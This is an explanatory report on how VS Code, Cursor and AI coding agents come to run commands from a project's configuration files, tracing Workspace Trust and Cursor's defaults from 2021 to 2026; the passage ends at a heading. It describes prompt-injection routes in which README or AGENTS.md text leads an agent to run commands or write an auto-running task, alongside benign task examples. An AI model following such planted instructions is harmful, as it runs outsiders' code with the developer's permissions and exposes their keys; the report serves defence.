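# How AI coding tools come to run commands from a project's configuration files, and the defences tried from 2021 to 2026

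## Why opening a project can run its code

Code editors and AI coding agents read configuration files in a software project, and some of those files specify commands for the editor or agent to run. Anyone who controls such a file can therefore run code on another developer's computer, sometimes before that developer has typed anything. Ordinary editors had this problem before AI agents existed. Agents have made it worse because they add new kinds of configuration file and because plain text can influence what they do.

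Developers usually keep a project in a repository, which is a folder of files together with the history of every change to them. A program called Git records that history. Sites such as GitHub host repositories, and cloning a repository copies all of it to the developer's own machine. The developer then opens the folder, called the workspace, in an editor to read and change the code. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code) is the most important editor for this report, partly because Microsoft publishes its source code and other companies have built their own editors from it. These editors are called VS Code forks, and the best known is Cursor. A fork keeps VS Code's file formats and most of its internal workings, but its makers choose the default settings.

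*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes a coding agent as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary program that runs the model in a loop. The model only produces text, some of which is a request to use a tool, such as to read a file, change a line or run a command. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to what the model has already seen, and calls the model again until the task is finished. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way in a terminal window. VS Code and Cursor have agents built in.

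All these programs run under the developer's own account, and so does every process they start. Desktop operating systems mostly set a process's limits by that account, regardless of the program or the source of its instructions. A command from a project file can therefore usually open whatever the developer can open, including the keys that log in to servers, cloud credentials, and the source code of every other project on the disk. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* names two likely targets, the `~/.ssh` folder and the `.env` files in which projects often keep access tokens. Agents have the same access by default. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* warns that agents running locally have no container around them and reach the system's resources directly. Where someone has set up a sandbox,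 the operating system or a virtual machine limits what a process can read, write or contact.

### Why projects carry commands

Everyone on a team needs to compile the code in the same way, run the same tests and use the same linter (a program that checks code for likely mistakes). These tools are command-line programs with many options, and colleagues who set them up by hand end up with slightly different results. So the team writes the commands into a file and commits it to the repository, and everyone who clones the project gets the same setup. In VS Code that file is `.vscode/tasks.json`. A settings file in the same folder can also specify a program to run, by giving the path to a linter. Microsoft warns in VS Code's *Workspace Trust* that because task definitions are part of the shared source code, people who clone a repository may run a malicious task without knowing it.

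Agents added two more kinds of command. An MCP server is a helper program that gives an agent extra tools, such as access to a database, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Under the specification, the agent program launches a local server as a separate process, so configuring one means naming a command to run. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set point, such as the start of a session or after each edit, for example to format code. Sharma and colleagues stress that a hook does not depend on the model's judgement. This makes hooks reliable for the team, but it also means that an attacker can run a hostile hook without having to manipulate the model. Anthropic warns that command hooks in Claude Code run with the user's full permissions and can delete any file the user's account can access.

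Donenfeld and Vanunu, researchers at the security company Check Point, describe the same trade-off in *Caught in the Hook* (2026). Claude Code's project settings are stored in the repository so that teammates get them automatically, but anyone who can commit to the repository can change them.

The practice is common among people who publish agent setups. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,660 public GitHub repositories that combine at least two kinds of agent component. Of these, 1,063 (40%) contain MCP configuration and 533 (20%) contain hooks or agent settings. The researchers looked for repositories that advertise or distribute agent tooling, so these shares are no guide to the average project. In 260 of the setups, an MCP entry names a package without fixing its version, so the code it fetches can change even if the line a reviewer checked stays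 the same.

### The direct route

Take a command that does no harm and only prints a line. As a VS Code task it looks like this:

```json
{
  "version": "2.0.0",
  "tasks": [
    {
      "label": "Greeting",
      "type": "shell",
      "command": "echo Hello from this project",
      "runOptions": { "runOn": "folderOpen" }
    }
  ]
}
```

Without the `runOptions` line, the task would run only when the developer picked it from a menu. The value `folderOpen` makes it an automatic task, which the editor starts as soon as the folder opens. Automatic tasks have legitimate uses, such as running a compiler that watches for changes.

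Someone commits the file, and a developer clones the repository and opens it. The editor finds the task and passes the text after `command` to the shell (the program that interprets typed commands), which prints the greeting. This is the direct route, in which a program reads a file and runs the command it names without involving a language model.

The developer can stop the command by reading `tasks.json` beforehand, but few people do. The next chance to stop it is the trust prompt, which an editor or agent shows once per folder to ask whether the user trusts the folder's contents. VS Code's version is called Workspace Trust, and according to its documentation page *Integrate with External Tools via Tasks*, automatic tasks never run in a folder the user has not trusted. Even in a trusted folder, the editor asks once whether to allow automatic tasks, unless a setting already allows or blocks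 them. An operating-system sandbox would not stop the greeting, because printing a line touches nothing that needs protecting. It would help if the command tried to read the developer's keys, but only if the sandbox enclosed the editor and everything the editor starts.

Security engineers use the term "trust boundary" for the point at which data from someone else gains the power to act with the user's permissions. In this example, the boundary is the user's answer to the trust prompt. The JSON above is only text until the user accepts, after which the tool can run it as a command.

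That one answer covers much more than `tasks.json`. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) lists other places where a project can influence what runs, including hooks, MCP servers, development-container settings, environment variables, startup files and ordinary executables. Some of these can take effect before the user has sent the agent anything. A reviewer has to find all of them, because an attacker needs only one. Datadog advises treating the decision to trust a project like running its setup script, which seems right, though a trust prompt rarely feels like that to the person clicking it.

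### The route through the model

An attacker can use the agent through ordinary text, without a special file format. Prompt injection is text that makes a model that reads it follow an outsider's instructions. Suppose the project has no `tasks.json`, but its README tells any AI assistant to begin by running `echo Hello from this project`. The developer trusts the folder, starts an agent and asks what the project does. The harness passes the README to the model. The model may treat the sentence as another fact about the project or as part of its task, in which case it outputs a request to run the command.

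Some files reach the model without the user asking. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes how an agent, on starting a session, looks for a file named `AGENTS.md` in the project and adds its contents to the prompt, where they stay for the rest of the session. The file is meant to hold a team's instructions for the agent, so anything an outsider writes in it appears among text the model is supposed to follow.

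There are more places to stop the greeting on this route than on the direct one. The model can decline to request the command. If the model does request it, the harness may show an approval prompt, which lets the user allow or refuse that particular action before it happens. The harness may instead approve the action automatically, using a fixed rule or a second model. Anthropic says that a second model now does most of this reviewing by default in Claude Code's interactive sessions. As on the direct route, a sandbox can limit what the command reaches.

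User approval is a weaker check than it appears from the list. An agent may ask for approval dozens of times in an afternoon, and NVIDIA warns that users get into the habit of approving without reading. Few users would refuse a command that looks as harmless as `echo`. Once approved, a command can write anywhere the user's account can, including outside the project folder.

The agent can also cause harm without running anything. Suppose it follows the sentence in the README and adds the greeting task to `.vscode/tasks.json`. The harness performs this as an ordinary file edit. The next time the folder opens, the editor finds the automatic task and runs it, as in the direct route. VS Code does not run agents in an untrusted folder, so the user has already answered the folder's trust prompt by the time an agent can write that file.

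Here the model can refuse to write the file, and the user can catch the edit by reading the changes afterwards, or beforehand if the editor asks for confirmation. The operating system can also block the agent from writing to any configuration file. NVIDIA lists this as a mandatory control and would not let the user approve exceptions from inside the editor. A sandbox that covers only shell commands would miss the edit because the agent's own editing tools run outside it, according to VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*.

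Even a developer who reviews every line of Git's usual listing of changes can run a script that the agent left behind. Git has its own hooks, which are scripts that run when a developer commits or pushes code, and Docker's *Workspace trust* warns that these do not appear in that listing.

### Why a model has no firm line between instructions and data

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. That sequence includes the harness's standing instructions, the user's request, the README and the output of the last command. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are tokens too, and training only makes a model likely to treat them as intended. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that attackers can get a model to follow planted instructions despite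 such training.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score a CV containing hidden text that tells the model to approve the candidate. The recruiter considers the CV to be data, but the model doesn't distinguish data from instructions. It only predicts the next token from all the text before it.

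Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database executes part of that text. A parameterised query prevents this by fixing the structure of the command first and then putting the visitor's text into a slot that the database never treats as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) places the two attacks in the same family and explains why this fix does not work for prompt injection. A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell the command from the contents of the slot, but English has no grammar of that kind, and a model learns to follow instructions wherever they appear.

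David C would rather drop the comparison, because it leads web developers to expect an equivalent fix. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Although the labels differ, the remedy in both accounts is to put the limits outside the model.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in a model that maps instructions and data into the same space of vectors (the lists of numbers that stand for tokens inside it) and has no enforced separation between them. The paper compares this to computer memory, which holds programs and data side by side, so an attacker can sometimes write data that the machine then executes as code. How often a given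 injected sentence succeeds against a given model still has to be measured.

Even a clean separation of instructions from data would not stop every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how hostile data can corrupt an agent's actions even when the agent follows no instructions in that data. For example, a developer might ask an agent to install whatever package the README recommends. If that package is malicious, the agent installs it simply by doing what the developer asked.

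### How hostile files arrive

The simplest way for an attacker to reach a developer is through a repository that the developer clones on purpose. Datadog's examples are a take-home exercise for a job interview, an open source project that needs debugging, and a sample application from a new vendor. Donenfeld and Vanunu add the honeypot repository, a useful-looking tool or tutorial that an attacker publishes and waits for people to find.

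A pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into a project, can include a configuration file alongside genuine improvements to the code. A maintainer who fetches the proposed version to test it has that file on their machine before merging anything.

A zip archive that comes by email or chat contains the same hidden folders as a clone. An archive of the whole folder can also include its Git hooks, which Git does not copy when someone clones the repository.

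An attacker can also take over a colleague's account. One commit to the company's repository then reaches the whole team with the next update. A trust prompt does little to stop this, since everyone on the team has already trusted the folder. Software packages can also bring malicious code into a project already in use. Datadog cites three malicious packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, that installed Claude Code hooks, which ran whenever the developer reopened the project.

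Donenfeld and Vanunu think such files get through because developers regard configuration as a description of the project and review it less strictly than code. This explains the direct route well, but the route through the model is even easier for an attacker, since the text can be anywhere the agent looks. NVIDIA's list of places that can carry such text includes commit history and replies from MCP servers. In Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code team member blames user trust decisions in repo based attacks* (2026), a member of the VS Code team argues that searching for particular suspicious files is incomplete because a malicious repository may contain nothing worse than a paragraph in a text document.

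## 2021: VS Code asks one trust question for the whole folder

VS Code could start a project's commands on its own for about two and a half years before it had a trust prompt. Visual Studio Code's *November 2018 (version 1.30)* (2018) release notes introduced the `folderOpen` value, which makes a task run automatically when someone opens the folder. VS Code's own developers used it while adopting stricter checks for null (missing) values in the editor's source code. The task started the checker whenever a colleague opened the repository, so that nobody would break the new rules without noticing. It ran only for colleagues who had allowed automatic tasks.

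### From an opened folder to a running shell

This is the greeting task again, with one more field:

```json
{
  "version": "2.0.0",
  "tasks": [
    {
      "label": "Greeting",
      "type": "shell",
      "command": "echo Hello from this project",
      "presentation": { "reveal": "always", "echo": true },
      "runOptions": { "runOn": "folderOpen" }
    }
  ]
}
```

The `label` is the name that appears in VS Code's menus, and it has no effect on what runs. The schema in Visual Studio Code's *Appendix* gives two values for `type`. With `shell`, the editor starts a shell to interpret the command, while with `process` it starts the named program directly. A shell is more flexible because it gives certain characters special meaning, so one line can run several programs in turn or feed the output of one into another.

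The `command` field holds the text to run, and if there is no separate list of arguments, VS Code passes that text to the shell unchanged. A task can also have a `windows` block whose command replaces the general one on Windows, so a reviewer who reads only the first `command` line may miss the command that runs on a colleague's Windows machine. VS Code also runs any other tasks that the task lists under `dependsOn`.

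`runOptions.runOn` also accepts the value `default`, which has the same effect as leaving the field out.

`presentation` controls only what the user sees. Normally the terminal panel comes to the front and shows the command and its output. A project can turn off both, which keeps background jobs from interrupting people, and it can have the terminal close when the task ends. The command still runs, so a developer who saw no terminal can't conclude that nothing ran. In an online discussion that Visual Studio Magazine reported in 2026, a researcher wanted VS Code to show a specific warning when a project has a tasks file, especially one whose presentation settings hide the commands it runs.

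Once the user has trusted the folder and allowed automatic tasks, VS Code replaces any variables in the command, such as `${workspaceFolder}`, with their values. It then starts the user's usual shell, or another if the task names one, in the project's top folder. By default, the shell receives the same environment variables as the editor. Developers often keep access tokens in those variables, so a command may be able to read them without opening a file. Finally, the shell runs `echo`, and the greeting appears in the terminal.

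Reading `tasks.json` does not always reveal what a task will do. Mertens (2026), in *Automatic Script Execution In Visual Studio Code*, demonstrated this with a harmless task that opens a message box as soon as VS Code opens the folder. The script is encoded in Base64, which turns data into letters, digits and a few symbols, so a reader sees mostly gibberish. Mertens compares automatic tasks to the macros that Microsoft Office can run when a user opens a document.

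### Settings that name a program

The second kind of dangerous file is `.vscode/settings.json`. VS Code reads settings from the user's configuration and from the project, and the project's values take priority while that project is open. Most settings are trivial, such as the number of spaces in an indent, but some hold the path to a program that the editor or an extension (an add-on for VS Code) will run.

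VS Code's built-in PHP extension has one called `php.validate.executablePath`. The extension checks PHP code for errors by running the PHP interpreter, and this setting gives the interpreter's location:

```json
{
  "php.validate.executablePath": "/usr/bin/php"
}
```

Here the path is the usual one on Linux. If it pointed to another program, perhaps one inside the project, the extension would run that program the next time it checked a PHP file. Nothing in this file looks like a command, and a reviewer who searched the project for `folderOpen` would miss the path.

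The two files can also work together. In an example from VS Code's documentation on tasks, a task formats Python code with a program whose path comes from a setting. The task's `command` field holds only a reference to that setting, so a reviewer has to look up the setting to learn which program will run.

Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust Extension Guide* warns extension developers about less obvious versions of the problem. An extension may pass a project's setting as an option to a command-line program, and the wrong option can do as much harm as the wrong program. An extension may also load modules from the project. JavaScript projects keep their packages in a `node_modules` folder, and an extension that uses the project's copy of a linter instead of the developer's own will run whatever is in that folder.

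### Why one question replaced many

Until 2021 Microsoft handled these cases one at a time, as Chris Dias, who worked on VS Code, explained on the product's blog that July. The extension for Jupyter notebooks, which are documents that mix text with runnable code, warned that JavaScript inside a notebook could run when the user opened certain displays. The extension for ESLint, a JavaScript linter, had a worse problem because it ran as soon as the workspace loaded. The team gave it their first modal dialog, which blocks the rest of the program until the user answers.

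Users therefore faced several questions with slightly different wording, and no answer covered the project as a whole. For the developers, each newly discovered weakness meant another prompt, which Dias compared to a game of Whack-a-Mole. He also noted that nobody had yet exploited VS Code in this way, and credited the outside experts who reported weaknesses. Workspace Trust replaced the separate warnings with one decision that the editor and all its extensions could consult. It came out in June 2021 with Visual Studio Code's *May 2021 (version 1.57)* (2021), whose release notes also present it as the fix for CVE-2021-34529. (A CVE is a public identifier for one disclosed software vulnerability.)

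The ESLint dialog had been unpopular, so the team's first design avoided a blocking dialog and quietly opened each new folder in Restricted Mode. A mark on the settings icon, and later a new security icon, showed users that they could decide whether to trust the folder when they liked. VS Code asked directly only when a feature needed trust to work.

In testing, people ignored the notification and did not notice the icons. Usage data showed that few people granted trust that way. In user studies, participants thought they had broken something and spent their time trying to get the missing features back. The team concluded that it had to ask at the start, before users got confused.

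Dias gave no figures for this. He described a usability problem, since people who overlooked the icons were still in Restricted Mode, where the project's tasks could not run. A dialog gets more people to answer, but the tests he reported don't show whether they answer well.

According to Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code's 'Workspace Trust' Can Restrict Automatic Code Execution* (2021), VS Code asks, "Do you trust the authors of the files in this folder?" It asks about authors because it cannot tell whether code is malicious, but the user may know where the code came from. The question works for a colleague's project but is less helpful for a stranger's repository. It can also mislead someone who knows the author but not who else has been able to change the files.

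Users complained about the dialog almost immediately. DevClass reported that Microsoft responded in version 1.58 by making the Workspace Trust settings easier to find and letting people choose when the Restricted Mode banner appears. Developers were still disputing the wording in 2026. One developer in the discussion that Visual Studio Magazine covered had used VS Code for years without knowing exactly what Restricted Mode was, and another thought the warning read like boilerplate. Daniel Imms of the VS Code team replied that "may automatically execute files" was accurate because the editor can't determine what every installed extension will do with a trusted folder. The team had considered a more detailed explanation but decided it was too much to read at that moment.

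Dias himself avoided the dialog by setting VS Code to open unfamiliar folders directly in Restricted Mode. When he wanted to trust one, he used the banner at the top of the window. This setup is close to the design his team had abandoned, and Microsoft made it the default in 2026. GitHub (2026) describes the change as letting users browse a new folder safely and trust it when ready.

### What Restricted Mode turns off

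A developer in Restricted Mode can read, search and edit every file in the project, but VS Code disables or limits the features that might run code.

In a restricted folder, VS Code does not run tasks or even list them. If a user tries to run or list them, VS Code asks whether they trust the folder, and it stays restricted if they cancel. Debugging is restricted in the same way because a debugger starts programs. The project can also make VS Code run a task before each debugging session, normally to build the program, but that task can include unrelated commands.

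The original 2021 list did not include the terminal. VS Code now blocks it too, because some shells run code from the folder they start in, for example by loading a `.env` file or a startup script that refers to the current directory, so opening a terminal can run a project's code before the user types a command. Developers who have configured their shell to prevent this can allow terminals in restricted folders again. AI agents were added to the list later still. VS Code's guide to Workspace Trust advises keeping a project restricted until someone has reviewed it for malicious content.

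VS Code keeps a list of settings that require trust. In a restricted folder, it ignores the project's values for those settings and applies the rest. Visual Studio Code's *October 2022 (version 1.73)* (2022) explains that users can still read and change the restricted settings there, even though the project's values have no effect. The settings editor marks the affected settings. Someone reviewing an unfamiliar project can therefore open the settings file and find a suspicious path without VS Code acting on it.

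Extensions are the hardest part, because other people write them and each has its own way of using a project's files. VS Code asks every extension's developer to declare whether it is safe in an untrusted folder, with one of three values:

| Declaration | In Restricted Mode |
|---|---|
| `true` | The extension works as usual, because nothing it does depends on trust |
| `'limited'` | The extension runs, but its developer must switch off the risky features |
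| `false`, or no declaration | VS Code disables the extension |

The rule in the last row made the feature safe to introduce. Thousands of extensions already existed in 2021, and many of their developers had never thought about hostile projects. Under this rule, an abandoned extension stops working in restricted folders, which is inconvenient but safe. Extensions that contain no program code, such as colour themes, keep working.

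The PHP extension is in the `'limited'` group. Developers of extensions in this group can give VS Code a list of settings. In a restricted folder, VS Code then gives the extension only the user's own values for those settings. If a project supplies a path for `php.validate.executablePath`, the PHP extension does not receive it until the user trusts the folder. The extension needs no extra code. For other features, the developer has to write code that checks with VS Code whether the folder is trusted before doing anything risky.

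Users can override an extension's declaration. Microsoft offers this for people who depend on an extension whose developer never made a declaration, but warns that there may be a good reason to keep the extension off.

### What Restricted Mode cannot stop

VS Code's guide states that a malicious extension can ignore Restricted Mode and run code anyway. The user has already installed the extension, so it can run commands without a hostile project supplying them. The extension's own developer declares whether it is safe, so someone who publishes malware can declare it safe. Dias described Workspace Trust as "helping good extensions make good decisions" and left bad extensions to a separate effort, which would check publishers' identities and require signatures. An honest developer can also get the declaration wrong by overlooking a setting that ends up in a command.

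Workspace Trust also has no effect outside VS Code. If a developer reads a project in Restricted Mode, then runs `npm install` in a separate terminal window to fetch its packages, the project's install scripts can run with the developer's full permissions. Even inside VS Code, a window with no folder open is trusted by default. VS Code also trusts GitHub Codespaces (development machines that GitHub hosts) and running Docker containers that the user attaches to without asking, on the grounds that the user should already trust them highly.

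The largest gap in protection comes after the user trusts the folder, because someone who wants only working code completion has to allow everything else as well. Imms made the same point about automatic tasks, arguing that disabling them would still leave a user who trusts a malicious folder vulnerable, because extensions can run code in many other ways.

### How trust passes to subfolders

VS Code records trust as a list of folder paths. Each entry covers a folder and everything below it, including projects the user adds later. The 2021 dialog had a checkbox for trusting the parent folder too, because the team had found that most developers keep all their code in one place. Anyone who ticked it would rarely see the question again, which Microsoft hoped would make up for the interruption.

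A single trust question per folder works well for people who keep trusted projects in a separate folder. Dias kept Microsoft's code in a trusted folder, `~/src`, and everything else in `~/scratch`, where he decided whether to trust each project. Imms does much the same with folders named `dev` and `playground`, and VS Code's guide suggests a similar split.

A developer who keeps every project in one folder can lose most of the protection with a single click. Suppose they trust `~/code` while opening a project from work, then a month later clone a stranger's repository into `~/code/interview-test`. Because the parent folder is trusted, VS Code opens the new project with every feature enabled and doesn't show the dialog. If the developer becomes suspicious, they won't find a button to restrict the new folder. VS Code instead displays a note that the trust comes from another folder, and the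 developer has to change the parent folder's entry or move the project.

Because the list holds only paths, VS Code does not ask again when an update adds an automatic task to a trusted project.

If a user adds a folder to a window that already has other folders open and says they don't trust it, VS Code puts the whole window into Restricted Mode, including the folders that were trusted before.

### The separate permission for automatic tasks

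Whether the greeting task starts in a trusted folder depends on a second control, which Microsoft has changed several times. In 2018, before Workspace Trust existed, users had to allow automatic tasks separately for each folder, and nothing else kept a new project's automatic tasks from starting. In July 2022 Microsoft added a general setting, `task.allowAutomaticTasks`, with the values `on` (always run them), `auto` (ask in each folder) and `off` (never run them).

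By the end of 2025 the default was `on`. The evidence is indirect but fairly clear. When the security company Jamf reported in January 2026 that VS Code ran a project's tasks once the user had trusted the folder, Imms did not dispute it, and said that the team planned to switch the default in version 1.109. So at some point after the middle of 2022, the trust prompt had replaced the older permission. Merging the two can be defended, since trust already allows so much else, but it removed the one question that was specifically about commands starting by themselves. Microsoft brought that question back in 2026. The default is now `off`, and VS Code asks for permission once in each trusted folder that has a task that starts by itself.

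### The greeting task in three states

If a developer clones the project with the greeting task and opens it in Restricted Mode, VS Code shows `tasks.json` like any other file but doesn't print the greeting, whatever the value of `task.allowAutomaticTasks`. If the developer picks the task from the menu, VS Code asks whether they trust the folder. If they cancel, nothing changes.

If the developer trusts the folder and automatic tasks are allowed, the shell starts and "Hello from this project" appears in the terminal without another prompt. The same happens each time they open the folder. With the default of late 2025, one click on the trust dialog was enough for this to happen, and no click was needed if a parent folder was already trusted.

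In the third state, someone has turned Workspace Trust off by setting `security.workspace.trust.enabled` to `false`. VS Code then behaves as it did before version 1.57, with no Restricted Mode and no trust prompt for the folder. The project's settings apply immediately, including any path to a PHP interpreter. For the greeting task, the only remaining check is the permission for automatic tasks. In 2018, the task would not have run until the user agreed. With `task.allowAutomaticTasks` set to `on`, opening the folder prints the greeting without that agreement. VS Code's guide advises against turning Workspace Trust off, but Cursor's makers turned it off by default.

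## 2023 to 2025: Cursor ships with the trust question switched off

Anysphere released Cursor in March 2023, less than two years after Microsoft added Workspace Trust to VS Code. Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136*, a guide to two flaws in how Cursor handled MCP servers, cites a Bloomberg report that the editor had over a million users by January 2025. Cursor did not ask those users whether they trusted a folder's authors unless they had changed a setting.

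### What a fork inherits

Cursor reads the same `.vscode/tasks.json` as VS Code, so a project's automatic tasks work in both. In October 2025 a user on Cursor's forum described a typical one, which starts the TypeScript compiler and leaves it watching for changes. In the thread, *runOn folderOpen tasks are not executed on startup* (2025), the user complained that the task ran when they opened the folder in a running editor, but not when Cursor started up and reopened the last folder by itself. Someone replied that the cause was the task system Cursor inherits from VS Code. This behaviour offers little protection, because the task still runs when someone opens a newly cloned project for the first time.

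Cursor also has Workspace Trust, but Anysphere set `security.workspace.trust.enabled` to `false`, so Cursor treats every project as if the user had already trusted it.

Cursor does ask for permission in other places. According to Cursor's *Agent Security*, the user must by default approve each terminal command that the agent wants to run, each new MCP connection and any change the agent makes to a configuration file. Cursor therefore asks before running `echo Hello from this project` if the agent proposes it, but runs the same command without asking if it is in the project's own task file and automatic tasks are allowed.

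### Three warnings

Someone raised the problem in a GitHub issue in November 2023. A maintainer replied that Workspace Trust was off by default in Cursor and that users could turn it on by setting `security.workspace.trust.enabled` to `true`. This account comes from *Cursor’s Magic Comes with a Catch*, which the security company Imperva published in September 2024 after finding the same weakness independently.

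The PHP extension's `php.validate.executablePath` setting gives the location of the PHP interpreter. Imperva's researchers made a project whose settings file set it to a script inside the project. When a user opened the project in Cursor and viewed any PHP file, the extension ran the script. The user did not have to build or debug anything. The demonstration used a shell script, so it worked on macOS and Linux, and Imperva expected a Windows version to need only minor changes. Imperva wrote to Cursor about the risk and had received no answer when it published.

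Imperva thought Cursor's makers had put convenience ahead of safety, and urged every user to turn the setting on. But many of the people who most needed that advice were unlikely to see it. Imperva mentions a video of an eight-year-old building a chatbot in Cursor, which has more than two million views. A newcomer like that has no reason to know that VS Code has a trust setting, or that Cursor ships with it off.

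The third warning was Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)*, published on 10 September 2025. It showed that Cursor allowed remote code execution (RCE) by running a task marked `folderOpen`, without a prompt, as soon as a developer opened the folder. This was easier to trigger than Imperva's case because the project did not need to contain a PHP file and the developer did not need to look at any file.

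That could only happen if Cursor also allowed automatic tasks without asking. Oasis rated VS Code with Workspace Trust enabled as lower risk because it showed the trust prompt before running such tasks.

Oasis called its finding a vulnerability, though no part of Cursor had malfunctioned. The task system ran a task specified in the project's files, and Anysphere had chosen to leave the trust setting off. A vendor can fix a coding error without most users noticing, but changing this default would have meant asking every user a new question.

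### What Oasis advised

Oasis told teams to turn on Workspace Trust and require its startup prompt, and to consider turning off automatic tasks as well. Both settings belong in the user's own `settings.json`, which is separate from the project's:

```json
{
  "security.workspace.trust.enabled": true,
  "task.allowAutomaticTasks": "off"
}
```

The first line protects against the attacks Imperva and Oasis described, for as long as the user leaves the folder untrusted. The second stops only the one Oasis described, because a hostile path to a PHP interpreter is a setting and works whether or not automatic tasks are allowed. The second line is still worth having because it continues to apply after the user trusts a folder and doesn't affect the AI features.

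Oasis recommended opening unknown repositories in an editor that can only display files, or in a disposable container or virtual machine. This takes more work, but it does not depend on anyone having listed every dangerous setting. If a project runs a command in a disposable environment, the command can reach only what is inside, so the developer's keys are out of reach unless they were copied in. Help Net Security's *Default Cursor setting can be exploited to run malicious code* (2025) adds that developers should load passwords and keys only when needed, so that other programs cannot read them the rest of the time.

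Oasis also advised security teams to search their repositories for task files containing `"runOn": "folderOpen"`. The search turns up legitimate tasks such as the TypeScript watcher, so someone has to read the results, and it misses hostile settings. The last suggestion was to watch for shells that the editor starts and unusual network requests just after a developer opens a project. By then the code is running, but an early alarm can give a company time to cancel stolen credentials before an attacker moves from the laptop to its build systems and cloud accounts.

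### Do AI features rule out a trust prompt?

Cursor told Oasis that Workspace Trust disables AI and other features, Help Net Security reported. The autumn 2025 version of Cursor's *Agent Security* gave the same reason, adding that people typically used Cursor for those features. It recommended a different tool, such as a basic text editor, for repositories that users did not trust.

This is true of Restricted Mode, but Workspace Trust keeps a folder in Restricted Mode only until the user trusts it, and the agent then works normally. With the feature on, most users would therefore have had to make one decision for each new folder, or one for a parent folder that held all their projects. A user who chose not to trust a project would have had something close to the basic text editor that Cursor was recommending anyway.

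Anysphere's command-line agent does show a trust prompt when someone starts it interactively in a new repository. In *--trust for interactive cursor-agent (or auto-trust new workspaces in CLI)*, a user who works across many folders complains about the prompt and asks for a way to skip it. The inconvenience is real, and Anysphere would hear about it often if its editor, which has over a million users, showed the prompt too. But the company evidently thinks a trust prompt is compatible with an agent.

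Antigravity, the VS Code fork that Google launched in November 2025, provides a better argument for Cursor's position. When users first open a folder, Antigravity prompts them to say whether they trust it. The AI security firm Mindgard reported in *Forced Descent* (2025) that after answering no, the chat panel showed the agent as loading and never finished. Mindgard concluded that the prompt was no meaningful barrier, because nobody could use the product's main features without accepting. If Cursor had switched on VS Code's version, many of its users would probably have clicked yes for the same reason. But some would have stopped to think about a stranger's project, and with the feature off, they saw no prompt.

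Both products use one switch to control whether agents are available and whether a project can start its own commands. VS Code turns agents off in untrusted folders because of prompt injection. That is a good reason to be careful with agents, but it doesn't justify letting a project start its own commands whenever an agent is available.

Other developers have let AI assistants work in a project without trusting its settings. IBM's *Workspace trust* documentation describes a restricted mode in which its coding assistant, Bob, still works but ignores the project's settings and does not connect to its MCP servers. Bob also asks before using any tool, even if the user has turned on automatic approval everywhere else. Zed, an editor with its own code base, introduced a Restricted Mode in December 2025 that blocks a new project's settings and any language servers (helper programs that analyse code)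 or MCP servers they configure. It does not block tools the user has installed for all projects, such as the AI assistant Copilot. By contrast, Theia IDE, an open source editor that largely follows VS Code's trust model, turns off its AI features in untrusted folders.

Cursor's conflict came mostly from the design of the switch it inherited. Some of the risk would remain under any design, because an agent in a hostile project still reads hostile text. Bob's defence against that relies on users reading a prompt before each action, which people stop doing when there are too many prompts. But Cursor could have avoided the whole argument with a much smaller change, by leaving Workspace Trust off and setting automatic tasks to `off`, as Oasis suggested to users. That would have stopped the greeting task without disabling any AI features, although Imperva's attack would still have worked.

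### The default in late 2026

After the Oasis report, Anysphere promised updated guidance but said nothing about changing the default. In September 2026 its documentation still described Workspace Trust as disabled by default, and the company does not appear to have announced a change since. Users have to edit their settings file to enable it. Organisations can enforce it on all their machines through mobile device management, the software they use to configure employees' computers.

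On 14 July 2026 Mindgard disclosed that Cursor on Windows would run a program named `git.exe` from a project's top folder when a developer opened the project. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told The Hacker News that VS Code does not do this and that Cursor introduced the behaviour after forking VS Code (*Cursor Flaw Lets Malicious Cloned Repositories Trigger Windows Code Execution*, 2026). A fork can evidently add ways for a project to run code as well as inherit them.

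Cursor replied the next day in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026). It described a "shared responsibility model", in which customers decide which repositories, prompts and tools to bring into their environment and Cursor gives them controls to manage the risk. Its bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for finding flaws, therefore generally excludes reports that depend on a malicious repository. Cursor offered Workspace Trust as the control for customers who expect to handle such repositories.

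A company can reasonably expect its customers to take some care over what they open. But programmers routinely clone strangers' code, and customers can only share the responsibility if they know the control exists. Many probably do not, since people in Microsoft's 2021 tests overlooked even icons on the screen.

It was also unclear whether Workspace Trust would have stopped this attack. The Hacker News pointed out that this depends on whether Cursor looked for Git before or after checking that the user trusted the folder, which Mindgard had not tested. Cursor fixed the flaw in August by finding Git itself and rejecting any copy inside the open folder. Users of version 3.13.25 or later get this protection without changing any settings. The same month, *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another flaw that let a repository run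 commands before the user had decided whether to trust it, so turning on Workspace Trust would not have fully protected users either.

Cursor's security page does not give its default for automatic tasks. Microsoft turned them off by default in VS Code in 2026, but Cursor, as a fork, gets that change only if its makers merge the newer code and keep the new default. Cursor users who want to be sure the greeting task will not run should set both options by hand.

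### Other forks

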